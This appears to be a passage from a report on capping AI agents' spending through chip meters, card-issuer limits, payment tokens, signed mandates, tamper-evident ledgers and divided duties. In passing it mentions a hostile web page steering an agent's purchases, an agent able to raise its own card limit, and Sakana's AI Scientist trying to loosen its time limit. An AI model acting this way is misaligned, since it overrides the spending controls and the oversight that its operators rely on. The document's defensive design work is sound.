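Even a perfect chip meter would not show the firm what the computing was for. A licensed chip would count cryptocurrency mining like ROME's against the same budget as legitimate work, or miss it altogether if it metered only floating-point operations, which mining barely uses. Attestation can help by showing which program ran, but a program that executes whatever code an agent writes could be doing almost anything.

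Software can sometimes infer what type of work a chip is doing. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power draw and network traffic recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested them against people trying to disguise their work. Even if a classifier correctly identified training on a chip, the firm would still have to find out whether anyone had asked for it.

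The chip's counter also doesn't measure price. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour (an invented figure), the firm's $10,000 would buy 5,000 chip-hours, or about 7.2×10²¹ operations at the speed in the example. If the price doubled, the same operations would cost $20,000, but the counter would show the same total. At $2 an hour, the licence for 10²⁴ operations would represent about $1.4 million of rented computing, so chip licences are designed for a much larger scale than this firm's.

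The counter also can't show which agent used the compute. When several agents use the same model, the software that runs it often combines their requests into one batch to save time. The chip then performs one set of operations for the whole batch, and only that software has a record of whose requests were in it. When an agent calls an outside provider, the firm has no access to the chips.

The firm can solve the last problem on its own machines by giving each agent a separate virtual machine and having any shared model's software record tokens by agent. It can then use the GPU's counters to check whether those records account for roughly all the chip's work, with electricity use as another rough check. Rental limits and the outside shutdown timer matter more for rented servers, because the bill depends on hours rather than operations.

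## Metering money in the payment network

When one of the firm's agents orders an office chair, a gateway or a chip has almost nothing to count, because the chair uses no tokens or computing time. But if the agent pays by card, the payment passes through a network such as Visa or Mastercard, and the company that issued the card can refuse it. However, the issuer checks the purchase against the spending limit before it knows the final price.

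### From checkout to final charge

Suppose an agent orders a $180 chair with a card that has a $200 limit.

1. Checkout. The agent enters the card number on the seller's website.
2. Authorisation request. The seller's payment processor asks the issuer, through the card network, to approve $180.
3. Limit check. The issuer compares the $180 with the limit and approves or declines.
4. Hold. The issuer sets $180 of the firm's money aside, but the seller doesn't have it yet.
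5. Clearing. The seller ships the chair and sends the final amount through the network. Sellers call this capturing the payment.
6. Settlement. The money moves to the seller's bank, and the final charge replaces the hold.

Several companies let businesses issue their own cards through software. Stripe's documentation for one such service, *Issuing authorizations*, describes step 3. Stripe checks that the account has enough money, that the card is active, and that the purchase fits the firm's spending controls. If the firm has set up its own server to decide on purchases, Stripe then asks it for a decision. Otherwise, Stripe approves the purchase.

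The limit applies only when a purchase is approved. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* says that neither spending controls nor the card's status affects a capture, the step in which the seller collects the money, and that captures of approved purchases always succeed. If a manager froze a card on the 12th, a seller could still collect for a purchase that Stripe approved on the 11th. Sellers usually capture within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days.

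The hold works much like a gateway's reservation, except that the seller chooses the amount and may request less than it eventually charges.

### A card for each agent

A virtual card is a card number without a physical card. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes giving each agent its own virtual card, which would let the firm using the agents see from the card statement which agent paid. Stripe can also issue a card that stops working after one purchase, so a copy of the number left in a browser would then be useless.

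A firm can restrict a card by amount, period, country and type of seller, but these limits are easy to get wrong. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* explains that a limit on one type of seller doesn't block the others. A card with a weekly limit of $40 for fast food could still pay for a flight unless the firm also listed the types of seller it allows. If the firm sets no limit at all, Stripe applies a default of $500 a day to each new card. With 20 cards, the firm's agents could then spend the whole monthly cap of $10,000 in one day.

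Stripe also offers a spending limit for each cardholder that covers all of that cardholder's cards. If the firm registered its 20 cards under one cardholder, it could set one monthly limit for all their purchases. A replacement card keeps the old card's limit and past spending, so an agent can't get a fresh budget by reporting its card lost.

According to *Spend Limits* by Lithic, another card-issuing company, a monthly limit covers about the last 25 days instead of restarting on the 1st. An agent with a $500 monthly limit could therefore spend $500 on the 1st and another $500 on the 27th. A manager who set a card's limit to zero to stop an agent would instead remove the limit.

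### Late totals and slow answers

Stripe adds up past spending on a "best-effort basis" and warns that the total may be up to 30 seconds late. If 20 agents have spent $950 of a shared $1,000 limit and each places a $40 order before the total updates, every order could pass, bringing their spending to $1,750. Lithic also warns that purchases may occasionally exceed its limits, and advises customers not to rely on those limits for exact balances.

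The account balance provides a second limit. Stripe deducts each approved amount from the balance when it places the hold, and mentions no similar delay in this deduction. The firm could therefore limit spending by keeping only the month's purchasing money in the account, as long as the account doesn't refill automatically.

It is better for the firm's own server to approve or decline each purchase. When Stripe requests approval for the $180 chair, the server can reserve the money in the same ledger that the gateway uses for model calls. Purchases and model calls then share one $10,000 cap, and the firm no longer depends on Stripe's late totals.

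If the server doesn't answer within two seconds, Stripe approves or declines the transaction according to a setting the firm has chosen. A firm that wants a real cap should choose to decline. Lithic's *Transaction Flow* says that the company declines the transaction if the answer is late or garbled.

Both companies describe an exception in which the card network may answer for an issuer that takes too long to reply, which the industry calls standing in. The network then declines the purchase for most Lithic customers, but some large customers can choose to have it approve. For those that do, the network could approve a purchase that the firm's server had refused if Lithic passed on the refusal too late. Stripe warns that it places no hold after a stand-in approval, although the seller may still collect the money.

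### How the final charge can differ

Stripe and Lithic document several other ways the final charge can differ from the amount the issuer approved, or arrive without approval.

| Event | Example | Does the issuer check the limit again? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher capture | a restaurant adds a tip | no |
| Incremental authorisation | a hotel adds $20 of room service to a $100 hold | yes |
| Fuel purchase | a pump requests $1, Stripe holds $100 by default, and the final amount follows | no |
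| Foreign currency | the exchange rate changes before capture | no |
| Offline sale | a terminal on a plane takes a card without contacting the issuer | the issuer never approved it |
| Force post | a seller sends a final charge without requesting authorisation | the issuer never approved it |
| Late clearing | a seller charges the card after the hold has expired | no |

Incremental authorisations are the safest of these for the firm, because it can refuse the extra $20 without cancelling the original $100. Force posts are the hardest to control. Lithic says its spending limits can't block them, though a customer can sometimes recover the money through a chargeback, which reverses a card payment.

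A Lithic hold typically expires after seven days, and the money becomes available again, but Lithic can't reject a charge that arrives later. If the firm's ledger also releases its reservation when the hold expires, an agent could spend that money before the seller collects it. As with a model call whose outcome is unknown, the ledger should keep the reservation until the firm has evidence that the charge isn't coming, such as the seller's confirmation that it has cancelled the order.

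### A $200 limit and a $215 charge

Suppose the issuer approves the $180 for the chair, and the seller then captures $215 because delivery cost more than expected. The final charge is 19% above the authorised amount and $15 over the firm's limit.

Whether the seller may do this depends on its type of business. Airwallex, another company that issues cards, lists in *Handle Overcaptures* how far a capture may exceed the authorised amount. For a $180 authorisation, the limits work out as follows.

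| Type of seller | Permitted excess | Highest charge | Is $215 allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, taxis, hairdressers | 20% | $216 | yes |
| Car rental | 15% or $75, whichever is greater | $255 | yes |
| Hotels and cruise lines | 15% | $207 | no |
| Other online purchases started by the cardholder | 15% | $207 | no |

An online furniture shop would fall in the last row, so it would be charging $8 too much. Even a $207 charge, which the rules permit, would exceed the firm's $200 limit. Airwallex says it has to honour such charges within the permitted range, and warns that they can push a customer's balance below zero.

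The card's brand and the seller's location matter too. Checkout.com, which processes payments for sellers, gives similar percentages for Visa in *Overcapture a payment*, but says they don't apply to sellers in the European Economic Area. For Mastercard, it lists only US restaurants and fast-food outlets, and only for cards issued in the US. Checkout.com rejects a seller's attempt to capture more than the rules allow. This protects the buyer, but the check happens on the seller's side, outside the firm's control.

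If an excessive charge gets through, the firm has to recover the money afterwards. In an example from Stripe, a seller authorises $75 and then collects $92, which is 23% more and exceeds even the restaurant allowance. The customer can dispute the extra $17 within 110 days of the charge clearing.

The firm could prevent most of this overshoot by leaving a margin. To keep the final charge within $200, it would have to decline authorisations above about $173 from online shops, or $166 from restaurants. Either rule would have blocked the $180 chair. Its server could instead reserve the largest permitted charge whenever it approves a purchase, so a $180 restaurant bill would take $216 from the shared cap until the final amount arrived. Lithic has a similar feature that increases the hold to cover expected extras such as tips and fuel. None of these measures would stop a force post, because the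 seller doesn't ask for approval.

### Tokens tied to an agent or a purchase

Anyone who obtains a card number can try to use it at any shop. A payment token replaces the card number with a credential that works only under certain conditions, such as with one seller and up to $180. If an agent leaked the token, a thief could do much less with it than with the card number. Payment tokens are unrelated to the tokens that measure a model's text.

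Stripe calls its version a Shared Payment Token. Hill explains in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that an agent can request such a token or a single-use card from Link, Stripe's digital wallet. Either can have limits on amount, currency and seller, and the agent never receives the owner's real card details. At launch, a person had to approve each request before the agent received anything. That is a strong control, but approving every purchase by 20 agents would take a lot of time. Stripe planned to let people set limits within which agents could act without approval.

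The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe introduced in 2025 for purchases through ChatGPT, uses the same idea. The shop receives a restricted-use token instead of the buyer's card number.

Visa and Mastercard can also issue tokens for agents, and Stripe lists both kinds among the credentials an agent can use. Mastercard's programme is called Agent Pay. In Visa's programme, Intelligent Commerce, the user gives the agent an instruction and confirms that instruction with a passkey, a login credential stored on the user's device, before the agent buys anything. Visa then supplies payment details that the agent can enter at an ordinary checkout.

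Visa advertises "network-level controls" for these purchases, but its contract terms for a related business product are more cautious. Under those terms, the controls apply only to Visa cards whose payments go through Visa's own network, and they depend on the data in each payment message. If a seller is registered under the wrong type of business, a limit based on business type could block a legitimate purchase or allow one the firm meant to block.

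Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, helps shops distinguish approved agents from malicious bots, but a shop that has verified an agent's identity may still not know how much the agent has already spent elsewhere.

These programmes are not yet available everywhere. A firm needs Visa's approval to use Intelligent Commerce for real purchases, and The Defiant's *Visa Rolls Out AI Agent Shopping Infrastructure Globally* reports that pilots in Asia-Pacific and Europe began only in early 2026. *Visa establishes early position in agentic commerce* (2026), an analyst report by 451 Research that Visa hosts on its site, describes a Visa service that connects sellers to four competing protocols. For now, ordinary virtual cards are more practical in one respect, because most sellers already accept them.

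### Google's signed mandates

A card limit specifies an amount and perhaps a type of seller, but not what the agent was supposed to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records that information in signed documents called mandates. Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and its development as a standard has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for login standards.

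AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases that a person approves individually and purchases that an agent makes on its own. For example, an agent buying a chair on its own would follow a five-step process.

1. A manager approves a rule, such as "an office chair for up to $200", on a screen that no AI model controls. The manager's signature creates two open mandates, one for what the agent may buy and one for how it may pay. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
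2. The agent fills a cart, and the seller signs the contents and price.
3. The agent signs two closed mandates, which a cryptographic fingerprint ties to that exact cart.
4. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment mandates against the manager's rule, then issues a payment token.
5. The seller checks the other pair of mandates and requests payment. Its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this cart, and both return signed receipts.

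AP2 requires ordinary code, not an AI model, to do the checking. This makes a mandate much stronger than a budget in a prompt. A hostile web page might persuade the agent to order a $900 chair, but it couldn't change the $200 limit the manager signed.

A mandate is less reliable for tracking total spending. Suppose the agent used the manager's mandate to order a $180 chair from each of two shops at the same moment. Each order would satisfy the $200 rule, but together they would cost $360. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the shopping agent must not create overlapping mandates unless it has received a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. This leaves the agent responsible for enforcing its own spending cap. A firm that wants to use mandates as a budget should make sure the company issuing the payment tokens keeps its own total for each open mandate and refuses the second order.

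Mandates also work only with sellers that support them. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for agents and sellers to exchange carts and orders, includes AP2 as an optional extension. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the extension is active only when both the seller and the agent's platform support it.

Even where it is active, a signed price of $180 doesn't by itself stop the seller from capturing $215 on a card. But the seller's signature on the lower price gives the firm good evidence for a dispute. AP2 leaves others to decide how a dispute should use that evidence.

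### Allowances on a blockchain

A blockchain can enforce a spending limit at the moment of payment. Under ERC-20, a widely used standard for digital currencies, a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) stores everyone's balances and spending allowances. The firm could give an agent an allowance of 200 digital dollars. When the agent pays, the contract checks the remaining allowance, moves the money and subtracts the amount in a single step, so two payments can't use the same part of the allowance. A payment of 215 would fail, because the contract checks the actual payment instead of an estimate.

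The rule and the ledger are therefore in one place, where the agent can't edit either. But anyone who holds the firm's own key can raise the allowance, and the basic standard has no monthly reset. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example of an agent paying through x402, a protocol commonly used for blockchain payments, so a firm could combine an allowance with a signed mandate.

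The contract has no information about events outside the blockchain, so it can't check whether the chair arrived or whether the agent bought another one with a card. It also can't distinguish the agent from a thief who has copied the agent's key.

### Where a card limit works as a cap

An agent that holds only a card number or a payment token can't change the spending limit, which is stored on the issuer's servers. The limit no longer protects the firm if the agent also has the key to the firm's Stripe account. Stripe offers tools that let agents create cards and cardholders, and its guide for agents describes using these tools to monitor spending and adjust limits. An agent with these tools could give itself a new card with a higher limit, so the firm shouldn't give them to any agent that buys things.

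A card limit can cover thousands of sellers, unlike a provider's hard limit. But the issuer's record normally shows an amount, a seller and a type of business, not what the firm received. A $180 payment to an office supplier could be for a chair or for gift cards, and the firm would need the invoice to find out.

A card limit is least useful for services that charge after use. In the DN42 case, AWS charged the operator's card only after the agent had used the machines. If the card had had a $500 limit, the issuer could have declined the charge, but the operator would still have owed AWS the money.

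Prepaid services are different because the customer pays first. Each of the three automatic recharges in the Codex case was a new charge that the issuer could have refused. Once an issuer refuses a recharge, the service should stop when the remaining balance runs out, or soon afterwards. The firm could put its prepaid web-search account on a separate card with a monthly limit of $300. The agents could then spend about $300 a month on searches, plus whatever was in the account at the start.

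Stripe allows recurring charges to continue on an expired card, so the firm can't end an agent's subscription by letting the card expire. The firm has to cancel the card to block further payments, and cancel the subscription to avoid owing more.

Payments by bank transfer, invoice or another company's card never reach the issuer, so its limit doesn't apply to them. The same is true of free credits, such as the ones the attacker used in METR's case.

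## Keeping a separate ledger that agents cannot rewrite

The firm's spending is now recorded in several unconnected places. The gateway records the model calls, the cloud provider records the server hours, the card issuer records most of the purchases, and an order paid for by bank transfer may appear only in an email. To compare its total spending with $10,000, the firm needs one ledger that covers everything, on a machine where the agents can't edit it.

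*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates fifty purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000 for a company willing to have $250,000 at risk in a day. A sudden price rise gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. When nobody kept a combined total, every order passed its own check, but the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. No run exceeded the limit when one shared ledger reserved money before each order. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions.

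### What an entry contains

The code review from the first example, which cost $0.275, would leave a record like this one.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | coding agent 7, according to its gateway key | shows who spent the money |
| Resource | model calls, provider A | separates tokens from servers and chairs |
| Quantity | 40,000 tokens in, 3,000 out | lets someone recalculate the charge |
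| Price version | list of 1 September: $5 and $25 per million | shows which prices the meter used |
| Reservation | $0.40 | shows what the enforcer set aside |
| Final charge | $0.275 | counts towards the cap |
| Authority for the cap | $10,000 for September, finance manager | shows who allowed this much spending |
| Time | reserved 14:02:07, settled 14:02:31 | helps match the entry to a bill |

The gateway writes one entry for the reservation and another for the final charge after the call. Both entries have the same call number, so if the gateway sends the second entry twice after a lost connection, the duplicate can be identified by its call number.

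The agent shouldn't supply any of these values. In Mohammadi's design, trusted software identifies the type of action by the tool and address the agent calls. If it can't identify the type, it charges the highest price that might apply. An agent therefore can't lower the charge for an order by describing it as refundable.

The authority field matters most when somebody makes an exception. If a manager agrees to an extra $5,000, Mohammadi would record it as a separate approved allowance and leave the ordinary budget unchanged.

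### One call as a double entry

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction changes at least two accounts, and the changes balance. The firm could use three accounts: money available under the cap, money reserved, and money spent. Their balances always add up to the cap. The table follows the code review through these accounts, starting with $9,200 spent, and leaves out the other agents.

| Entry | Available | Reserved | Spent | Sum |
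|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | $800.00 | $0 | $9,200.00 | $10,000 |
| Reservation | −$0.40 | +$0.40 | | $0 |
| Final charge | +$0.125 | −$0.40 | +$0.275 | $0 |
| Correction | −$0.015 | | +$0.015 | $0 |
| Afterwards | $799.71 | $0 | $9,200.29 | $10,000 |

In double-entry accounting, the changes in each entry add up to zero, so a simple check would find an entry left half-written by a gateway crash. It wouldn't find a wrong amount recorded on both sides.

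In this example, the firm learns a week later that the provider had raised its output price to $30 per million tokens, so the call cost $0.29. A bookkeeper adds the missing $0.015 in a correcting entry that refers to the original and gives the reason. The price version then helps the bookkeeper find every other call with the same mistake.

If the firm changed $0.275 to $0.29 in the original entry, nobody could later reconstruct why the enforcer let subsequent calls through, because it relied on the old figure. Edits would also make honest corrections indistinguishable from attempts to hide spending, whereas if the firm never edits entries, any change to an old one is suspicious.

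Some databases can enforce this rule. Microsoft's *Explore Azure SQL Database Ledger* describes append-only tables that reject all updates and deletions, and recommends them for accounting systems. A person who controls the database's underlying files might still bypass the restriction, so the firm also needs a way to detect changes.

### Three entries in a hash chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

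In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the previous entry's hash. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones. Somebody has changed the price of the rented server from $48.00 to $4.80.

| Entry | What its hash covers | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Code review, $0.275 | entry 1 | 4f9a | 4f9a |
| 2. Rented server, $48.00 | entry 2 and the hash of entry 1 | b27c | 61d3 |
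| 3. Office chair, $180.00 | entry 3 and the hash of entry 2 | e805 | 0c9e |

If the culprit changes only the price, anyone who recalculates the second hash will get 61d3 instead of the b27c recorded in the ledger. If the culprit replaces that hash too, the third hash no longer matches, even though the chair's entry is unchanged. To hide the change, the culprit has to replace every hash from the second entry onward.

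Somebody who holds the whole ledger, such as the database administrator, can easily change an entry and rebuild the chain. A laptop can recalculate a million hashes in seconds, and the rebuilt chain will pass every internal check. The only evidence of the change would be a copy of the original hash e805 that the administrator couldn't reach.

### Destroying the key after each entry

In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey proposed a way to protect old log entries on a machine that an attacker might later take over. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. After writing each entry, the machine uses the key to calculate an authentication code that covers the hash chain so far. It then replaces the key with the key's hash and destroys the old key.

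Because nobody can run a hash function backwards, an intruder who takes over after entry 500 will find the key for entry 501 but can't recover the earlier keys or forge codes for the first 500 entries. The trusted computer still has the original key, so it can calculate all the later ones and check every code.

Schneier and Kelsey say this method can't control what an intruder writes to the log after taking over the machine. The intruder can also delete old entries, and the trusted computer will discover the loss only when the two machines next communicate. To prevent deletion, the firm would need to record entries on something that can't be erased, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who tracked down a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

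They also note that the problem goes away if the machine has a reliable and secure connection, because it can send each entry to the trusted computer immediately. A gateway has to be online to work, so the firm should usually choose this simpler option. The original method is more useful for equipment that is often offline. It also assumes that the machine had not been compromised at the start, but a dishonest administrator could have kept a copy of the first key.

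### Merkle trees and short proofs

If the firm's outside accountant keeps a copy of the ledger's latest hash, checking one purchase against it requires recalculating the chain from that purchase onwards. A Merkle tree makes this check much quicker.

The ledger software hashes every entry, then pairs the hashes and hashes each pair. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, the first round leaves four hashes, the second leaves two, and the third leaves the root.

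To prove that entry 3 is in the ledger, the software gives the accountant the entry and three hashes: the one for entry 4, the one covering entries 1 and 2, and the one covering entries 5 to 8. The accountant hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final result matches the root.

Each doubling of the ledger adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so proving that an entry is in a ledger of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. At $0.275 per call, the firm could make about 36,000 calls a month. With two entries per call, the ledger would reach a million entries in about 14 months.

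In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach compared a hash chain with their tree on a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log could take 800 megabytes with the hash chain, but only 3 kilobytes with the tree. On one core of a 2009 processor, their prototype recorded 1,750 events a second, far more than 20 agents are likely to need. It could also prove that the results of a search, such as one for all of an agent's purchases, were complete.

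A second kind of proof, called a consistency proof, shows that a later ledger extends an earlier one. Suppose the accountant saved the root when the ledger had four entries, and the ledger has since grown to eight. The software supplies one hash covering entries 5 to 8, which the accountant combines with the old root. The result should equal the new root, but won't if somebody has changed any of the first four entries. Some other ledger sizes require a few more hashes, but the proof stays short even for a very large ledger.

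### Checkpoints that somebody else keeps

Each of these proofs depends on a trustworthy root. If the operator supplies both, it can build a false ledger with valid proofs. The firm therefore needs somebody outside the operator's control to keep checkpoints, which are signed notes of the root, the number of entries and the time.

The outside accountant could do this by receiving an automatic email. A root reveals almost nothing about the entries under it, so the firm could even publish its checkpoints.

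The interval between checkpoints determines how much spending an operator could still rewrite. If the agents spend $50 an hour, a day between checkpoints leaves $1,200 exposed, while 30 seconds leaves about 42 cents. Schneier and Kelsey say a system's designer should set the interval according to how often takeovers seem likely to happen.

A dishonest operator could also keep two ledgers. The accountant would receive checkpoints from a ledger showing that the server cost $48, while the manager would see one showing that it cost $4.80. Each ledger would pass every check until the accountant and the manager compared roots. Crosby and Wallach therefore want checkpoints to circulate among several auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible.

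A witness, which is a computer that belongs to someone else, can do some of this work automatically. It stores the last checkpoint it saw and signs a new one only after receiving a valid proof that the two are consistent. If the manager and the accountant accept only checkpoints with the witness's signature, the operator can't easily maintain two ledgers. Schneier and Kelsey suggest a similar arrangement in which machines record each other's latest hash. The firm's gateway and its card-approval server could do this, but it would add little protection if the same person administered both.

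Certificate Transparency uses these ideas on a very large scale. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and a wrongly issued certificate could help a criminal impersonate a bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs. Nordberg (2014) points out in *Auditable logs?* that these logs are built from Merkle trees like Crosby and Wallach's. Under the IETF standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log doesn't produce the proof, that is evidence that it isn't operating correctly.

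The firm's ledger could give the gateway a signed receipt for every entry in the same way. But nobody outside the firm has a reason to watch its spending, whereas many organisations have a reason to watch the certificate logs. The firm therefore has to recruit its own witnesses and make sure they check. Vanhove (January 2026) wrote in *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable* that many customers of Microsoft's ledger feature never run the procedure that would detect tampering.

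### An ordinary database, a managed ledger or a blockchain

An ordinary database is the cheapest place to keep the ledger. The firm lets the gateway and the card server add entries and gives no one else write access. It still has to trust the database's administrator, who can usually change those permissions.

Speed shouldn't be a problem. Mohammadi's ledger took 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm a charge at three levels, covering the agent, its task and the whole company. That test kept everything in memory, and a real ledger would also have to save each entry to disk. Detailed audit logging can also slow a system more than expected. AWS found that, in a heavy case, it cut the throughput of one of its databases to about a third.

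Until recently, AWS also sold a database designed for this job, Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB), which linked its records in a hash chain and let customers verify them. AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* lists QLDB as closed since 31 July 2025, and AWS no longer supports it.

AWS's *Replace Amazon QLDB with Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL for audit use cases* suggests replacing QLDB with Aurora, one of the company's ordinary databases. AWS acknowledges that Aurora keeps no permanent, immutable history, and that users with the right permissions can alter the tables that record changes. It recommends moving those tables to a separate audit database. AWS also offers a live feed of database activity that administrators can't interfere with, but customers have to save the feed elsewhere before it expires. These measures restrict who can change the record but don't provide QLDB's cryptographic proofs.

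The company Noah kept its internal ledger in QLDB, then moved millions of records to Aurora and built its own audit trail (Noah, 2025). A firm choosing a managed ledger should plan for a similar migration. Before signing up, it should check that it can export every entry with its hash and verify the entries with software the vendor doesn't control.

Microsoft still sells two managed ledgers. The first is a feature of its SQL databases. Vanhove (2024) writes in *Moving from Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) to ledger in Azure SQL* that it costs nothing extra, though he works for Microsoft and was addressing Amazon's former customers. Customers can set the database to produce a checkpoint every 30 seconds if anything has changed and send it to separate storage. Microsoft warns customers to lock the rule that makes this storage unalterable. The database also saves a record whenever somebody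 restores an old backup. This matters because restoring a backup would remove the records of everything the agents had spent since it was made.

Microsoft's second product, Azure Confidential Ledger, keeps the records on three nodes that use trusted execution environments. In March 2025, Microsoft cut its price to about $3 a day, plus the cost of any extra storage. Without extra storage, that is about $90 a month, or 0.9% of the firm's cap. Microsoft is still developing the product, according to *Confidential Ledger* (Snodgrass, 2026), an analyst's review from September. Customers can now back up the ledger to their own storage and inspect it offline, which should make it easier to leave the service.

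A blockchain spreads the ledger over many computers run by different operators. The vendor MolTrust uses one for agents' records, as its founder describes in Kroehl (2026), *Trust Without Trusting*. Both parties to a transaction sign a record of it, and MolTrust then puts a checkpoint covering those records on Base, a public blockchain. Even Kroehl warns against depending on any single blockchain, because it can halt, censor transactions, rewrite recent history or split in two.

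Putting every entry on a blockchain is harder to justify. Microsoft quotes the oil company bp, which looked for an alternative to its blockchain because development was slow, the records were hard to search and the system was expensive to run. Microsoft chose the quotation to sell its own product, but the complaints are plausible for a blockchain used as an everyday database.

| Option | Cost | Delay | Whom the firm must trust |
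|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary database with restricted writes | little beyond the database | usually milliseconds | the database's administrator |
| The same database with outside checkpoints | some programming and a witness | as above; entries since the last checkpoint are exposed | at least one witness |
| Azure SQL ledger | nothing extra, according to Microsoft | checkpoints every 30 seconds | whoever controls the checkpoint storage |
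| Azure Confidential Ledger | about $3 a day, plus extra storage | no figure | Microsoft's software and the protected hardware |
| Blockchain | network fees and more programming | until the network confirms the entry | the blockchain's rules and its continued operation |

For the example firm, an ordinary database with frequent outside checkpoints is probably enough. If it already uses Azure SQL, it can turn on the ledger feature and schedule the verification. Blockchains make more sense when several companies share a ledger and none of them will let another run it. Whichever the firm chooses, the gateway needs the balance immediately to decide whether to admit a call, but it shouldn't wait for a checkpoint, which can follow a few seconds later.

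### Missing entries and false readings

A ledger can perfectly preserve a false reading, such as the zero tokens a meter recorded for the cancelled reply, and the Merkle proof for that entry will still be valid. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious program could put garbage in their log, and promise only that nobody can later hide or alter it undetected. Mohammadi similarly notes that the shared ledger keeps recorded charges within the budget, but real losses can still exceed it if prices are out of date or somebody misclassifies an action.

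A second signature, as in MolTrust's records, helps when the buyer and the seller measure use independently. The seller would refuse to sign a record of 300 tokens if its own meter showed 3,000.

Missing entries are harder to spot than false ones. Deleting entry 5,001 breaks the chain, but if the gateway never wrote an entry for a call, entry 5,001 describes the next call and the chain stays intact. Writing the reservation first catches some of these cases, because a reservation without a final charge shows that something is missing. This doesn't help with calls that bypass the gateway, like those in the Codex case, which appear only in the seller's records.

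## Dividing duties between spenders, approvers and record-keepers

A ledger won't reveal a false purchase if the same person ordered the item, approved the payment and wrote the entry. Accountants therefore assign different people to authorise a transaction, hold the money or goods, record what happened, and check the record. The example firm needs the same division, but some of its workers are programs, and several of those programs may run on the same AI model.

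### The accounting rule and its computer version

In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, says managers in federal agencies should consider separating authority, custody and accounting. In computer systems, GAO wants to prevent any one person from controlling every critical stage of a process or overriding an automated process. It accepts that separation can't stop all fraud, because two or more employees may collude.

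Clark and Wilson (1987) turned the rule into a design for computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. In their purchasing example, somebody has to authorise the order for a chair, record its arrival, record the invoice and authorise payment. A person who does all four can pay a fictitious supplier for a chair that never existed, but if a different person does each step, the same fraud requires a conspiracy.

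In Clark and Wilson's design, people can change important data only through approved programs, and the system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. For example, a firm might let its bookkeeper run a correction program on the ledger but not open the ledger in a database editor. Clark and Wilson also held that anyone who can approve a program must not be allowed to run it. Otherwise, somebody could write a program that hides their own purchases, approve it and run it.

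*Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, sets out these rules in more detail. Under these controls, people who administer access controls shouldn't also administer audit functions. Nobody should have more access than their job needs, and this also applies to "processes acting on behalf of users", which fairly describes AI agents.

NIST's options for protecting audit records include storing them on a physically separate system, giving some administrators read-only access, and requiring two people to approve any deletion. NIST also suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. These measures complement the ledger's outside checkpoints, which can reveal a deletion but not prevent one.

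### A permission table for the firm

The firm could divide power over its agents' spending between the team leader, who directs the agents' work, and the engineer, who runs the servers.

| | Spend | Set the cap | Write to the ledger | Change prices | Stop an agent | Hold administrator credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | through the gateway | no | no | no | only themselves | no |
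| Gateway | only for agents | no | new entries | no | yes | no |
| Team leader | only through agents | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Finance manager | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Bookkeeper | no | no | corrections | no | yes | no |
| Engineer | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Outside accountant | no | no | no, reads only | no | no | no |

The finance manager controls both the cap and the price list because changing prices is another way to change the cap. If someone halved every price on the list, the $0.275 code review would count as about $0.14, and the agents could run up $20,000 in real charges before the meter reached $10,000. If someone else controlled the price list, two people could raise the cap. The accountant can check the manager's prices against the sellers' published ones.

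Almost everyone may stop an agent, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a delayed one. NIST similarly drops the requirement for two approvals when public safety calls for an immediate response. Restarting the agent should require the finance manager's agreement because it allows spending to resume.

Some combinations of powers are dangerous enough to forbid, whether the holder is a person or a program.

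| Forbidden combination | What the holder could do |
|---|---|
| Spend and set the cap | raise the cap whenever the money runs out |
| Spend and change prices | make purchases count for less than they cost |
| Spend and write to the ledger | record a false refund |
| Set the cap and write to the ledger | allow extra spending, then invent an earlier approval for it |
| Spend and hold administrator credentials | switch off the cap or create a key that bypasses the gateway |
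| Hold administrator credentials and keep the only checkpoints | rewrite the ledger and the evidence against it |
| Spend and maintain the meter's code | exempt some requests from the count |

This firm could easily create the last combination by accident. Some of its agents write software, so it would seem natural to ask one to fix a bug in the gateway. The agent would then be writing the program that limits its own spending, which Clark and Wilson's rule is meant to prevent. Sakana's AI Scientist tried to loosen its time limit when it had similar access. The ban should also cover the libraries the gateway loads, the scripts that install new versions, and the tests used to decide whether a new version is ready.

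Agents can also become more expensive without anyone changing the cap. AWS recommends a cost review before an agent gets an expensive tool, a better model or more autonomy. At the firm, the team leader could request such a change and the finance manager could approve it.

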